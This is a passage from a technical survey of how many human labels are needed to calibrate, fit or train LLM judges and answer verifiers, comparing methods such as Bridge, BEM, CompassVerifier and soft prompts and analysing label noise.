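A more realistic approach is to label the passages that a search engine ranks highest. Agichtein and colleagues tried this with BM25, a standard formula for ranking texts by keywords. Labels for the top three passages changed alpha by between −0.001 and +0.031. Labels for the top 64 raised it by 0.05 to 0.11, while 16 balanced labels raised it by 0.10 to 0.18 on the same test passages. The 64 labels helped less, probably because the top of a keyword ranking contains few examples of some grades.

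An unbalanced set of labels can be worse than no labels. In one test, fewer than five of the 64 labelled passages per query were relevant on average, compared with about half of the test passages. The programs marked only about a quarter of the test passages as relevant. Alpha for relevance was between 0.33 and 0.38, compared with 0.50 without any labels for the query. Warning Opus that relevant passages were under-represented raised alpha to between 0.41 and 0.46, still below 0.50.

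Balanced labels caused the opposite problem on Robust04. Only 3.5% of the test documents were relevant, but more than half of the labelled ones were. The classifier marked far too many documents relevant, and its alpha was 0.13. When Agichtein and colleagues moved its cut-offs so that each query had the correct share of every grade, alpha rose to 0.39. Much of the error therefore came from the cut-offs, and the ranking was better than an alpha of 0.13 suggests.

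A developer can reasonably use a balanced set for fitting, but should calibrate on a random sample of the outputs the judge will see, because calibrating on the balanced set would violate exchangeability. An assessor who doesn't know the grades could approximate a balanced set by labelling passages from across the range of a prompted judge's scores, although Agichtein and colleagues did not test this.

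### Rescaling a prompted judge with 20 to 320 labels

A developer with only 20 labels in total can still use them to correct a prompted judge's scores. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, propose a method called Bridge, which assumes that a person and a judge both have a hidden score for each output. The judge's hidden score is a stretched version of the person's, plus adjustments for features that the judge likes more or less than people do:

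z_judge = β × z_human + γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + …

Each x is a feature such as length or the amount of bold text, and its γ measures the judge's bias towards it. An ordinal logit model then turns each hidden score into a rating, with one set of thresholds for people and another for the judge.

Neither hidden score is directly observable, so Maia Polo and colleagues use what they call the "logit trick". They take the probability that the judge assigns to each possible rating and find the hidden score that best reproduces those probabilities. With only two ratings, this is the log-odds of the higher one. They can then rearrange the equation above to express the human score in terms of known quantities:

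z_human = (z_judge − γ₁x₁ − γ₂x₂ − …) / β

An ordinary ordinal regression on the human ratings estimates β, the γ values and the human thresholds.

Suppose a judge gives a 95% probability that an answer is good, so its hidden score is 2.94. If fitting gives β = 2, a human threshold of 0.5 and no feature effects, the human score is 2.94 / 2 = 1.47. The probability that a person calls the answer good is then 1 / (1 + e^(−(1.47 − 0.5))), or about 73%. In this case, Bridge is the same as Platt scaling applied to the judge's log-odds.

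Maia Polo and colleagues tested Bridge with six judges, including GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.1-8B. The human labels came from BigGen Bench, where people rated answers on a five-point scale, and Chatbot Arena, where users chose between two answers or declared a tie. They fitted Bridge without any features to 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320 labels, using ten random draws at each size, and averaged the results over the judges.

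Bridge and plain logistic regression on the judges' raw probabilities both had better accuracy, calibration error and cross-entropy than the raw probabilities alone on both sets. Bridge never did worse than the plain regression and was clearly better on BigGen Bench, probably in large part because it fits fewer parameters. On a five-point scale, Bridge has five parameters and the plain regression has about 24, which is a lot to estimate from 20 labels. For the three outcomes in Chatbot Arena, Bridge has three and the plain regression has about eight.

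Like Platt scaling, Bridge without features cannot change the order in which a judge ranks the outputs. Adding features can change it, but finding which ones a judge values differently than people do takes far more data. Maia Polo and colleagues tested dozens of features on the full sets and found, for example, that people liked longer answers more than the judges did. When they repeated the tests on a tenth of the BigGen Bench ratings, which is a few hundred, they recovered only 14% of the differences that were significant in the full set. With half of the ratings, well over 1,000, they recovered 60%. With half of the Chatbot Arena data, more than 2,000 comparisons, they recovered 46%. A developer who finds no length bias with 300 labels therefore should not conclude that there is none.

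The labelled examples can also go into the judge's prompt. Maia Polo and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini and up to 80 examples. This method did only slightly better than the raw judge and worse than Bridge. But they used a single random split and one small model from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about current judges.

Newer models seem to make better use of examples. In the search experiments, Agichtein and colleagues gave the same labelled passages to Claude Sonnet 5.5 and had it grade up to 100 passages per request. On the 2021 set, its alpha rose from 0.64 without labels to 0.71 with 16 and 0.77 with 64. On the 2020 set, it rose from 0.50 without labels to 0.53 with 16 and 0.64 with 64. The examples concerned the same query as the passages Sonnet was grading, which probably made them more useful than examples from unrelated tasks. The judge must process the examples again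 with every request, and on the 2021 set, using 64 of them more than doubled the cost of Sonnet's grading.

### Asking each rater more questions

Another way to get more from a limited number of rated outputs is to ask several questions about each one. For *LLM-RUBRIC*, Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2024) had 24 raters each rate about 31 of 250 artificial conversations about Microsoft's cloud service, for a total of 741 ratings. Raters answered nine questions about each conversation, one about overall satisfaction and eight about specific qualities such as naturalness, citations and conciseness.

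GPT-3.5 answered the same nine questions. A small neural network then used the probabilities of GPT-3.5's answers to predict how satisfied a particular rater would be. Most of the network's weights combined a part shared by all raters with an adjustment for the individual, so the network could learn that one rater was strict or cared more about citations than another.

On a scale of 1 to 4, always predicting the average satisfaction gave a typical error (root mean square) of 0.82. GPT-3.5's own satisfaction score did slightly worse, at 0.86. Training a network on about 590 ratings to calibrate that score for each rater reduced the error only to 0.80. Using all nine of GPT-3.5's answers reduced it to 0.40. In a pilot test, adding examples to the prompt had not helped significantly.

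The raters' answers to the other eight questions were also useful as training data. Hashemi and colleagues first trained the network to predict all nine answers and then concentrated on satisfaction. The error on 223 conversations with real users rose from 0.42 to 0.53 without the first stage, and to 0.60 without the adjustments for individual raters. The 741 ratings contain nearly 6,700 separate answers, so comparing them with 741 yes/no verdicts would be misleading. But once someone has read a long conversation, answering eight more questions probably takes less time than reading and rating eight more conversations.

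The size of the improvement is doubtful because the published figures are inconsistent. The correlation between predicted and actual satisfaction was 0.40, so the predictions can explain at most 16% of the variance in the ratings, and their error on the same ratings must be at least about 0.75. An error of 0.40 would mean explaining about three quarters of the variance. Differences between strict and lenient raters are unlikely to account for the inconsistency, since the one-question version could learn those differences too and its error was still 0.80. The correlation was only 0.20 for the one-question version, so the extra questions probably helped, but perhaps by much less than the errors suggest.

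### Correcting judges that accept too much

Some developers want to know what share of a new model's outputs is acceptable but don't need a verdict on each one. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem using feedback that language models wrote on 366 faulty Python programs by school students. Experts labelled every comment from six models as valid or invalid. Of fourteen language models prompted to judge the comments, most accepted more than 96% of the valid ones but rejected less than 25% of the invalid ones.

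If g is the true share of valid comments, v⁺ the share of valid comments that a judge accepts, and v⁻ the share of invalid comments it rejects, then:

share accepted = g × v⁺ + (1 − g) × (1 − v⁻)

Suppose 90% of comments are valid and a judge has a v⁺ of 0.97 and a v⁻ of 0.20. The judge will accept 95.3% of all comments, made up of 87.3% that are valid and 8% that are invalid. Anyone who knows v⁺ and v⁻ can work backwards from 95.3% to the true 90%, but if they think v⁻ is 0.25, they will get 92.3%. Estimating v⁻ well requires many invalid examples, and each model's labelled comments contained only 40 to 123.

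Jain and colleagues fitted g for all 14 models, and v⁺ and v⁻ for all 14 judges, to the full table of acceptance rates. A penalty kept the estimates close to the values known from labelled comments. They repeated this with labels for zero to five of the six models and measured the largest error on the remaining ones. With no labels, the largest error averaged 15.8 percentage points. With labels for one model, it fell to about that of their best voting scheme, which rejected a comment if at least four judges objected. With labels for five models, it was 1.2 points.

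Each model's comments took roughly 870 to 1,230 labels, so the best result, with five labelled models, needed around 5,000. The improvement from one labelled model to five is also partly due to how error was measured. The largest error is picked from five errors when one model is labelled, but only one error is left when five are, and it would be smaller on average even without any real improvement.

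The six models were also very similar. Five had between 92.8% and 95.4% valid comments, and the sixth had 86.5%. Predicting each model's share as the average of the other five, without using a judge, gives an average error of 2.3 points. The regression's average error is lower, at 1.2 points, but a test on models of more varied quality would be more convincing.

Jain and colleagues suggest saving labels in future by concentrating on comments that the judges disagree about. This would probably find useful examples, but the 14 judges unanimously accepted more than a quarter of the invalid comments. These would never be labelled, so the judges would appear better at catching errors than they are. Some labels would still have to come from a random sample.

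### Thousands of labels for choosing or training a judge

Developers can also use labels to choose between prompted judges without fitting anything. Salinas, Swelam and Hutter (2025), in *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost*, searched 4,480 combinations of model, prompt and settings for the judge that best agreed with people's choices between two answers. They ran every combination on a ninth of the human-labelled comparisons, the best third of the combinations on a third of the comparisons, and the best ninth on all of them. This takes a third of the computation of a full search but doesn't reduce the number of human labels needed, because the best ninth are still run on the whole set.

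More labels do not make a fixed judge agree with people more often, but they make its agreement rate easier to measure. With 6,500 comparisons, Salinas and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points, enough to tell a judge with 50% agreement from one with 48%. (Ties were a third possible outcome.)

With so many candidates, the winner's score will also be partly due to luck. If all 4,480 were equally good and their errors were independent, a test on 500 comparisons would make the best one look about 8 points better than it was, and a test on 6,500 would make it look about 2 points better. Real candidates have similar errors, so the overestimate would be smaller, but the winner still needs to be tested on labels not used in the search.

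*Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy* (Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues, 2026) uses the largest training set, with 9,615 replies by shopping chatbots. Three people rated each reply from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation, and the researchers trained soft prompts to predict the rounded average of their ratings. Each soft prompt had 32 vectors, or about 131,000 numbers for the larger of the two Llama models. The researchers used only one training size, so the experiment cannot show how many of the 9,615 labels were necessary.

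Soft prompts improved agreement for all four models on all three ratings. The gains were large for the smallest model, Qwen 3.5 0.8B, whose alpha rose from −0.76 to 0.75 for bias and from −0.75 to 0.74 for toxicity. But an alpha of −0.76 is far worse than chance, and a judge can score that low by misusing the scale. The untuned Qwen models gave nearly every reply a 1 or 2 for bias and toxicity, although most of the human toxicity ratings were 4 or 5. Llama 3.1 8B partly reversed the toxicity scale, and flipping its scores alone raised alpha from −0.54 to 0.39.

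Better instructions fixed much of this without any training. When Janusko and colleagues replaced their short instructions with the human raters' guidelines, alpha for toxicity rose from −0.40 to 0.76 for Qwen 3.5 9B and from −0.54 to 0.64 for Llama 3.1 8B. The soft prompts still did better than the guidelines, but by much less than they beat the short instructions.

With a soft prompt, Qwen 3.5 9B also beat two larger commercial judges, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra, on all three ratings. Those judges had only the short instructions, and the full guidelines might have helped them too. Janusko and colleagues trained each soft prompt from two starting points and reported whichever did better on the test set, which slightly favours their method. This matters little for Qwen 3.5 9B, whose results hardly changed with the random seed, but more for the small Llama model, whose results varied a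 lot.

To test whether the training carried over to other material, they ran the toxicity judges on 940 texts from ToxiGen, a collection of statements with human toxicity ratings. Before tuning, three of the four models had negative alphas. After tuning, Qwen 3.5 9B did best with an alpha of 0.62, the larger Llama reached 0.41, and the two small models had only modest agreement. Part of this improvement may come from learning which end of the scale means "toxic". That would help with any text and should not take thousands of labels to learn.

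### Comparing the results

| Design | Human labels | Gain | Where the gains slowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs for each search query (Agichtein and colleagues) | 0 to 16 per query, 64 in separate runs | Alpha up 0.10–0.17 with 16 labels on three sets, 0.03 on Robust04 | After the first 4, but probably still rising at 64 |
| Fine-tuned classifier for each query (same study) | 4 to 16 per query; 64 to 256 in another test | Alpha up 0.08–0.15 from 4 to 16 labels | Still rising at 256 |
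| Bridge (Maia Polo and colleagues) | 20 to 320 in total | Better accuracy and calibration than raw scores | No stated plateau; finding specific biases took over 1,000 |
| Network using nine questions (Hashemi and colleagues) | 741 ratings of nine answers each | Correlation up from 0.20 with one question to 0.40 | Gain is for the full set |
| Correction for over-accepting judges (Jain and colleagues) | 0 to about 5,000 | Largest error down from 15.8 to 1.2 points | After about the first 1,000 |
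| Soft prompts (Janusko and colleagues) | 9,615 | Alpha up by as much as 1.5 | One training size |

The label counts are not directly comparable. Sixteen labels for each of 54 queries is 864 labels, more than twice Bridge's largest training set. Most of the 864 don't help with a new query, while Bridge's 320 labels can be used for every future output of the same kind.

The gains also depend on how bad the judge was at the start. The soft prompt that raised alpha by 1.5 started from a model that was misusing the scale, while the programs started from one that already agreed fairly well with the assessors. The experiments also measure different things. An estimate of a model's overall quality can be accurate to within 1.2 points even if most individual verdicts on bad outputs are wrong, as they were for the judges that Jain and colleagues used. Someone deciding which answers to send to users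 would need far more accurate verdicts.

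## Trained judges against string matching and untrained LLM judges

When developers have a reference answer for each question, they can judge a new answer by comparing the two strings, training a classifier on human verdicts about pairs of answers, or prompting a language model to compare them. In 2022, training on human verdicts was clearly more accurate than comparing strings. By 2026, strong prompted judges agreed with people on about 97–99% of short factual answers without any training on such verdicts, so training is now worthwhile in fewer situations.

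### Exact match and token F1

Exact match accepts an answer only if it is identical to a reference answer, usually after software has removed punctuation and words like "the". Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words:

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the reference + words in the answer)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer). If there are several references, the highest score counts. Turning F1 into a verdict requires a threshold, such as 0.5.

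Bulian and colleagues give examples of both measures failing on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. One question asks whose army liberated Warsaw in 1806. The reference is "Napoleon's", so the answer "Napoleon" scores zero on both measures. Another asks how NP and co-NP, two classes of computational problems, are believed to be related. The reference is "NP is not equal to co-NP", and the wrong answer "P is not equal to NP" shares five of its six words with it, which gives an F1 of about 0.83 (the paper lists 0.84).

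String matching also fails for other reasons. "0.5–1.4 m" scores zero against "50–140 cm", although the lengths are the same. "Rain" scores 0.67 against "infrequent rain", although it omits the important word. "Secondary school" scores 0.8 against "secondary school teachers", but it is a good answer only because the question asked what types of teachers were retiring. *Evaluation of Semantic Answer Similarity Metrics* (Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus, 2022) shows that an abbreviation can also score zero, as "the NFL" does against "National Football League".

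Researchers still use exact match because it is free and gives the same result every time. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses it to grade HotpotQA answers, but uses a prompted Llama-3.1-8B for TriviaQA and SimpleQA.

### A classifier trained on 9,090 human ratings

Bulian and colleagues wanted a judge that would accept any answer at least as good as the reference. An answer counted as equivalent if the rater judged it not completely different from the reference and at least as informative to the asker. Unlike F1, this definition is not symmetric. An answer that adds a useful detail to the reference passes, but one that omits a detail may not. When an answer was related to the reference but fell short, the rater also recorded whether it left out important information and whether it added misleading or excessive information.

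The raters gave 23,260 ratings of 17,655 examples. The 9,090 training examples had one rating each and came from SQuAD's training questions. To get realistic mistakes on those questions, Bulian and colleagues trained five models, each on four fifths of the questions, and had each model answer the remaining fifth. The rest of the ratings cover answers from three other question-answering systems, BiDAF, XLNet and Luke. The researchers left out exact matches because they need no judging.

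Raters judged 55% of the answers that exact match had rejected to be equivalent to the reference. When two raters judged the same answer, they agreed 92% of the time.

Bulian and colleagues then trained BERT on the 9,090 examples to produce BEM (BERT matching). The table shows how often each method agreed with the raters on 5,831 test examples, taken from documents not used for development.

| Method | Accuracy |
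|---|---|
| Exact match | 54.7% |
| Token F1, threshold 0.5 | 76.0% |
| Token F1, threshold tuned on the training labels | 82.9% |
| BEM | 89.7% |

Exact match rejects every answer in this test, so its 54.7% accuracy is the share of answers that people rejected. BEM beats ordinary F1 by 13.7 points, but tuning F1's threshold closes about half the gap. Tuning that one number should take far fewer than 9,090 labels. Closing the other half required a model that could learn which differences in wording matter. The study used only one training size, so we can't tell how many labels that took.

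BEM was almost as accurate when it saw only the two answers as when it also saw the question. On XLNet's answers, its accuracy was 89.3% with the two answers alone, 90.7% with the question added, and 89.5% with the passage added as well. Bulian and colleagues suspect that too few training examples depended on the passage for the model to learn how to use it. When they inspected 100 examples, only 2–3% required a close look at the passage.

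BEM also estimated the accuracy of whole systems better than exact match did. Exact match put the three systems 7 to 12 points below the human figure, while BEM was within 1.4 points for each. Comparisons between systems of similar accuracy were still unreliable. XLNet and Luke were nearly equal by human verdicts, at 96.7% and 96.8%, but Luke scored about a point higher on exact match, F1 and BEM.

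Those figures are based on up to six reference answers per question. With only one reference, F1's estimates of the systems' accuracy fell by about 7.5 points and BEM's by about 4. Using a trained judge can therefore save some of the work of writing extra references.

In another application, a system returned a set of possible answers, calibrated so that 90% of sets would contain a correct one. When it was calibrated with SQuAD's own references, the sets averaged 11.3 answers. Human equivalence ratings reduced the average to 4.3, because more of the answers counted as correct. BEM's verdicts did as well as the human ratings, while F1's gave sets averaging 6.9 answers.

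BEM first showed signs of trouble on answers unlike those it was trained on. Bulian and colleagues tested it on 300 non-matching answers to NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions in which the system has to find its own sources, and it agreed with their verdicts 87% of the time. In a small experiment, they also found that BEM generally accepted answers with extra details, such as a more precise date, even though a model might have invented them. BEM's training answers had all been copied from a passage, so few contained invented details.

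### Why BEM failed on ROPES

In *CFMatch*, Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024) tested BEM on ROPES, a set of questions about cause and effect in briefly described situations. They had the language model FLAN-T5 XL answer 1,688 questions, marked the answers by hand, and counted how often each automatic method disagreed with their marks.

| Method | Disagreements with people | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
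| Exact match | 102 | 94.0% |
| Token F1, threshold 0.3 | 303 | 82.0% |
| Token F1, threshold 0.5 | 51 | 97.0% |
| Token F1, threshold 0.7 | 100 | 94.1% |
| BEM | 702 | 58.4% |

All 102 of exact match's errors were correct answers that it rejected, such as "12 noon" for "12 PM". BEM typically erred by accepting wrong answers. It treated "more" as equivalent to "less", "Wednesday" to "Thursday", "planet A" to "planet B", and "turn off" to "on". Li and colleagues explain that the classifier represents the meanings in each pair as close together. Words that appear in similar sentences tend to get similar representations, and opposites appear in very similar sentences.

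ROPES contains many such pairs because many of its questions offer two alternatives, and the wrong answer to such a question is usually the opposite of the right one. One question, for example, asks whether there will be more or less blue ice at a glacier than on a frozen lake. BEM's training data probably contained few such errors. Raters had accepted 70% of the answers in it, and many of the wrong ones would have been unrelated phrases from the same passage. BEM could do well on those answers without learning that a single word can reverse an answer's meaning.

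F1 did well on ROPES for an equally narrow reason: "more" and "less" have no words in common. No threshold could fix all its errors, because the correct answer "more blue ice" (reference "more") and the wrong answer "planet A" (reference "planet B") both score 0.5. The best of the three thresholds was also only apparent after the answers had been marked, and choosing 0.3 would have produced six times as many errors.

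Results were very different in *Encyclopedic VQA* (Mensink, Uijlings and colleagues, 2023), which asked detailed questions about animals, plants and landmarks in photographs. To check the quality of the data, experts answered 100 of the questions, three experts to a question, with the relevant Wikipedia page open. Another person then judged whether each answer matched the reference. BEM agreed with that person 96% of the time. Exact match agreed only 68% of the time, even with allowances such as accepting a year off by one, and it erred only by rejecting good answers.

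The two results are compatible. The answers in the photograph study came from careful people who could look up the facts, and for 86 of the 100 questions, at least two of the three answers matched the reference. So a judge that accepted every answer would probably have done quite well. The study is good evidence that BEM recognises correct answers worded differently from the reference, but it had too few wrong answers to test for the weakness seen on ROPES.

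BEM's training labels were plentiful and consistent, but they all came from SQuAD, and the ROPES answers were not statistically exchangeable with them. A few hundred labelled ROPES answers would probably have helped more than thousands of extra SQuAD ones, but Li and colleagues did not test this. They included all 1,688 ROPES answers in the training data for their own classifiers and tested the classifiers on other material.

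### More varied training data

Li and colleagues took their marking rules from human quiz competitions, including the television show *Jeopardy!*, whose judges have long had to rule consistently on unexpected answers. One rule requires exact numbers unless the question asks for an approximation. If the reference height of a giraffe is "16–20 feet", the answer "18 feet" is wrong because it is not a range.

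The researchers had GPT-4 write 4,234 examples that followed the rules. GPT-4 had particular trouble with the rule about numbers, and when the researchers checked 300 examples, mostly for that rule, they had to correct or discard 245. The final training set combined 3,989 synthetic examples with BEM's 9,090 examples and the ROPES answers. They used it to train a new BERT classifier and a logistic regression whose features were individual words plus precision, recall and F1.

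The test used 371 answers from *Jeopardy!* contestants, including many on which the judges had reversed their first ruling. A BERT classifier trained only on BEM's data agreed with the final rulings 27.5% of the time, and the extra training data raised this to 34.2%. The logistic regression improved from 32.9% to 36.4%. Adding alternative names from Wikipedia helped every method, and the best result was 39.9%.

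All of these results are bad. About 68% of the contestants' answers were correct, so a judge that accepted every answer would have agreed with the experts that often. The extra data made the classifiers less strict on hard cases, but still far too strict to be useful there.

On ordinary questions, BERT probably had the opposite problem and accepted long, plausible answers that were wrong. The classifier trained on BEM's data passed 83% of the answers that Llama 2 7B gave to NQ-Open from memory, while exact match passed 4%. Li and colleagues had no human verdicts for the full set, so the share of correct answers is unknown, but such a small model is unlikely to have answered 83% of the questions correctly.

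The logistic regression's main advantage over BERT was speed. It marked about 10,000 answers in 14 seconds, while BERT took 10 minutes on a GPU and 98 minutes on a CPU. Exact match and F1 each took 2 seconds.

Adding training data aimed at one known weakness had only a small effect in an earlier study. Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus found that similarity models had particular trouble with names, so they retrained one on about 40,000 pairs of names, many of them labelled by another model. On NQ-Open answers that had no words in common with the reference, its rank correlation with human ratings rose from 0.21 to 0.25. Numbers were also a problem, with one model giving "eleven" and "11" a similarity of 0.89 in one order and 0.09 in the other.

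### Verifiers trained on many models' answers

Reasoning models made marking harder because they may write pages of working, revise their answers along the way, and give the final answer in an unexpected format. A rule that looks for the text after "The answer is" can easily extract the wrong text. Several groups responded by training larger judges, usually called verifiers, on answers from many models to many kinds of question.

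Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xVerify*, collected 191,600 answers from 19 language models to questions from 24 datasets. Their final training set had 43,204 examples, some of which were variations of others, for instance with a formula written differently or option B changed to option 2. GPT-4o provided most of the labels, judging every answer twice under different prompts. People labelled the harder mathematics problems and the cases where GPT-4o's two verdicts differed.

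The researchers trained 14 verifiers, with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. They also made a second test set to check for the kind of failure that BEM had on ROPES. This set used seven datasets that were not in the training data, and some of its answers came from four new models. People checked the labels in both test sets. Every verifier was more than 95% accurate on both. The smallest beat all the other methods except GPT-4o, and a 3-billion-parameter version also beat GPT-4o.

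Human corrections probably helped the small model do better than GPT-4o, which supplied most of its labels, because they covered cases where GPT-4o was inconsistent. It probably also helped that comparing two answers is a narrow task. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, so this result does not show that a small verifier would beat a current prompted judge. The new datasets also had the same four formats as the training data: multiple choice, mathematics, short answers and classification.

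Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CompassVerifier*, used human effort more selectively. They had three sizes of Qwen2.5 judge over 1.3 million answers and discarded those on which all three agreed, since even weak judges could handle them. DeepSeek-V3 then judged the rest under several prompts. The answers on which its verdicts agreed went into the training pool, and people labelled most of the others, mainly for the test set.

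A model can make the same mistake under every prompt, so agreement between prompts does not guarantee a correct label. Liu and colleagues therefore had experts check 5,000 labelled answers and write down why the judges had gone wrong. They grouped the reasons into more than 20 error types and generated new training examples for each. For instance, judges tended to accept any formula that was mathematically equal to the reference, even when the question asked for the simplest form. When a reference listed several acceptable answers, some judges accepted only responses that gave all of them, although one was enough.

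In this design, the 5,000 human checks supplied explanations as well as labels, and each explanation could lead to many new examples. However, the study's test set excludes proofs, open-ended questions and numerical answers without a clear tolerance, which are also the cases where people would find it hardest to agree.

*AutoVerifier* (2026) describes a way to learn from errors by turning recurring mistakes into written rules, without training a model's weights. Mechanical rules become code, which must pass a test on earlier cases before it is used. Rules that need judgement go into the prompt of a language model, which handles whatever the code cannot. This method beat earlier verifiers on four benchmarks and reduced calls to the language model. Developers can also read and change the rules, unlike the weights of a trained verifier.

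### How accurate prompted judges are with a reference answer

Researchers in 2026 often used a prompted judge and checked a sample of its verdicts against people's. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 mark one-sentence answers to factual questions. *DocScope* (2026) tested several judges on questions about long documents. In *AMA-Bench*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) asked what had happened during AI agents' long tasks, such as browsing websites or fixing software.

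Other checks used more technical or open-ended material. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) used solar cell calculations, with computed answers rather than human ratings as the ground truth. *Peerify* (2026) used a judge to decide whether two claims from peer reviews meant the same thing. *Every Time I Hire a Linguist, Inference Costs Go Down* (2026) used a judge for open-ended outputs.

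| Study | Judge | Material | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Reliability of Language-Model Judges* | Claude Opus 5.5 | Solar cell calculations | 99.4% |
| Goloburda and colleagues | GPT-5 | Facts with several right answers | 99.3% |
| Goloburda and colleagues | GPT-5 | Facts with one right answer | 98.0% |
| *DocScope* | GPT-5.5 | Questions about long documents | 96.7% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | Questions about agents' past actions | 92.7% |
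| *Peerify* | GPT-5-mini | Whether two claims are the same | 89.3% |
| *Reliability of Language-Model Judges* | Qwen3-14B | Solar cell calculations | 88.4% |
| *Reliability of Language-Model Judges* | Qwen3-8B | Solar cell calculations | 85.0% |
| *Every Time I Hire a Linguist* | GPT-5.4-mini | Open-ended outputs | 83% |

Agreement was highest for short answers that were either right or wrong and lowest for open-ended outputs. This is partly because the strongest models happened to judge some of the clearest questions. In the solar cell study, three judges did the same task, and their agreement ranged from 85.0% to 99.4%. The material also matters. In *Peerify*, the same judge agreed with the human annotator on 94% of pairs when the claims came from one model and on 84% when they came from another, whose claims were often long or unclear out of context.

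Human disagreement also limits a judge's possible score, because when annotators disagree about whether an omission is serious, no judge can agree with all of them. Three annotators checked the open-ended outputs, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.76 by Fleiss' kappa. In *DocScope*, the annotators' agreement was 0.89 by Krippendorff's alpha.

Goloburda and colleagues also report 100% agreement on a third type of question, which was deliberately too vague to answer. There was no reference answer, and GPT-5 only had to decide whether the model had asked for clarification. The five models they tested did so between 0% and 3.5% of the time, so a judge that labelled every response "answered" would also have scored close to 100%. The 98.0% and 99.3% figures are more meaningful, although they rest on one annotator and 50 answers per model.

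About 80% of the solar cell answers were wrong, so rejecting every answer would have given about 80% agreement. Qwen3-8B's agreement of 85.0% is not much better. It accepted 17% of the wrong answers, and because there were so many, it estimated the tested model's accuracy at 32.5% instead of about 20%.

By Zhao and colleagues' figures, people rejected 3.6% of the answers that the judge Qwen3-32B accepted. People accepted 205 of the 300 answers. The judge wrongly rejected 15 of those and wrongly accepted 7 of the other 95, so it accepted 197 in total. Its error rate among accepted answers would meet a 5% target on this sample, but 7 errors are too few to be confident about the true rate. Four other prompted judges agreed with Qwen3-32B on between 84.7% and 92.8% of the same answers, so switching to one of them could change the verdict on between 7.2% and 15.3%.

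These figures are not directly comparable with BEM's 89.7%. BEM's test left out every exact match, while the prompted judges' samples probably included many easy cases. The answers the prompted judges graded also came from newer models and were usually full sentences. Still, a developer with short factual questions and good references can now expect high agreement from a strong prompted judge, and would need a specific reason to collect thousands of labels for a classifier.

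### When training on labels is still worthwhile

Cost is a good reason to train a judge only at very large volumes. In *DocScope*, judging one question cost about $0.0015 with GPT-5.4 and $0.0038 with GPT-5.5. At those prices, checking 7,500 answers would cost between $11 and $29, probably less than paying someone to label a few hundred. But 100 million verdicts from GPT-5.4 would cost about $150,000, which makes a small verifier more attractive. Reinforcement learning can require verdicts on that scale, and Liu and colleagues designed their verifier partly to supply rewards during training. Even then, a developer may be able to use an existing verifier without collecting new training labels.

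**Open-ended answers** leave more room for improvement, since the judge in the table disagreed with the annotators on 17% of them. Labels can show which omissions or additions the annotators consider serious. The judge needs new features or training on the text to learn these distinctions, because it cannot learn them through rescaling of its scores.

**Local rules** can make a generally sensible verdict wrong for a particular purpose. A quiz may require a range for the height of a giraffe, while a search engine's users would be happy with "18 feet". Such a rule is worth writing into the prompt first. Goloburda and colleagues told their judge to ignore extra description but to reject an answer that offered two candidates when only one was right. In their hallucination study, Valjakka and colleagues also found that better instructions alone improved results very substantially.

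Labels are useful for finding rules that nobody thought to write down. A developer can collect a few hundred verdicts, look at the cases where the judge disagrees with them, and add a rule for each recurring mistake, which is roughly what *AutoVerifier* automates. Training a classifier on those verdicts makes sense only if the remaining errors follow a pattern that is hard to put into words. The training set would also need to include the kinds of wrong answer the classifier will see in use, or the classifier could fail as BEM did on ROPES.

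Training a judge is most useful when there are no reference answers. In the solar cell study, the small prompted judges were close to chance when they could not see the correct answer, so much of their accuracy had come from the reference. Without it, Qwen3-14B accepted 45.7% of the wrong answers and about 59% of the right ones, the latter estimated from its other figures. Qwen3-8B accepted 58.0% of the wrong answers and estimated the tested model's accuracy at 62.1%, about three times the true figure.

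*Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) compared two ways of choosing among several sampled solutions to mathematics problems. One was to ask the model to judge them without reference answers, and the other was to take the most common answer. For models with fewer than 7 billion parameters, judging was significantly worse in all four tests. At 7 billion, it was 2.0 points worse on one set of problems and 1.3 points worse on another, differences small enough to be due to chance with 150 questions. Zhang and colleagues had earlier found that a verifier trained to judge beat the most common answer at about this size.

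The comparison suggests that training caused the difference, but the two results come from separate studies with different set-ups. It also concerns small models, and a much stronger prompted judge might solve the problems itself. When a judge cannot answer the questions reliably, human verdicts add information that the prompt lacks. Gui and colleagues designed their judge for this situation, where the simplest alternative, relying on the model's own confidence, let through too many errors.

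## Experiments that corrupt the labels

Human verdicts contain mistakes, and the damage depends on how a developer uses the labels. Random mistakes in the fitting labels mostly mean that the judge needs more labels. The same mistakes in the calibration labels can stop the judge from accepting anything. Mistakes can be more dangerous when people pass bad outputs more often than they reject good ones, because they can make a judge accept too many bad outputs while its measured error rate looks fine.

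### Random errors in the fitting labels

Suppose people would accept 90% of the outputs in one group and 50% in another. If a random 20% of the labels are wrong, the recorded shares are 74% and 50%, so the gap shrinks from 40 points to 24. In general, if a share ρ of yes/no labels is wrong at random, an output with a true probability p of being acceptable gets the label "acceptable" with probability

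q = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)p

Every difference between outputs is therefore multiplied by 1 − 2ρ. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting the smaller difference takes roughly 1/(1 − 2ρ)² times as many labels.

| Share of labels wrong | Labels needed, relative to clean ones | To match 500 clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.23 times | 617 |
| 10% | 1.56 times | 781 |
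| 20% | 2.78 times | 1,389 |
| 30% | 6.25 times | 3,125 |
| 40% | 25 times | 12,500 |

The formula underestimates how many labels are needed when people's verdicts are very predictable, because flips then also make the labels more variable. For outputs that people accept 90% of the time, estimating that rate equally well takes about 2.6 times as many labels when 10% of them are flipped as when none are.

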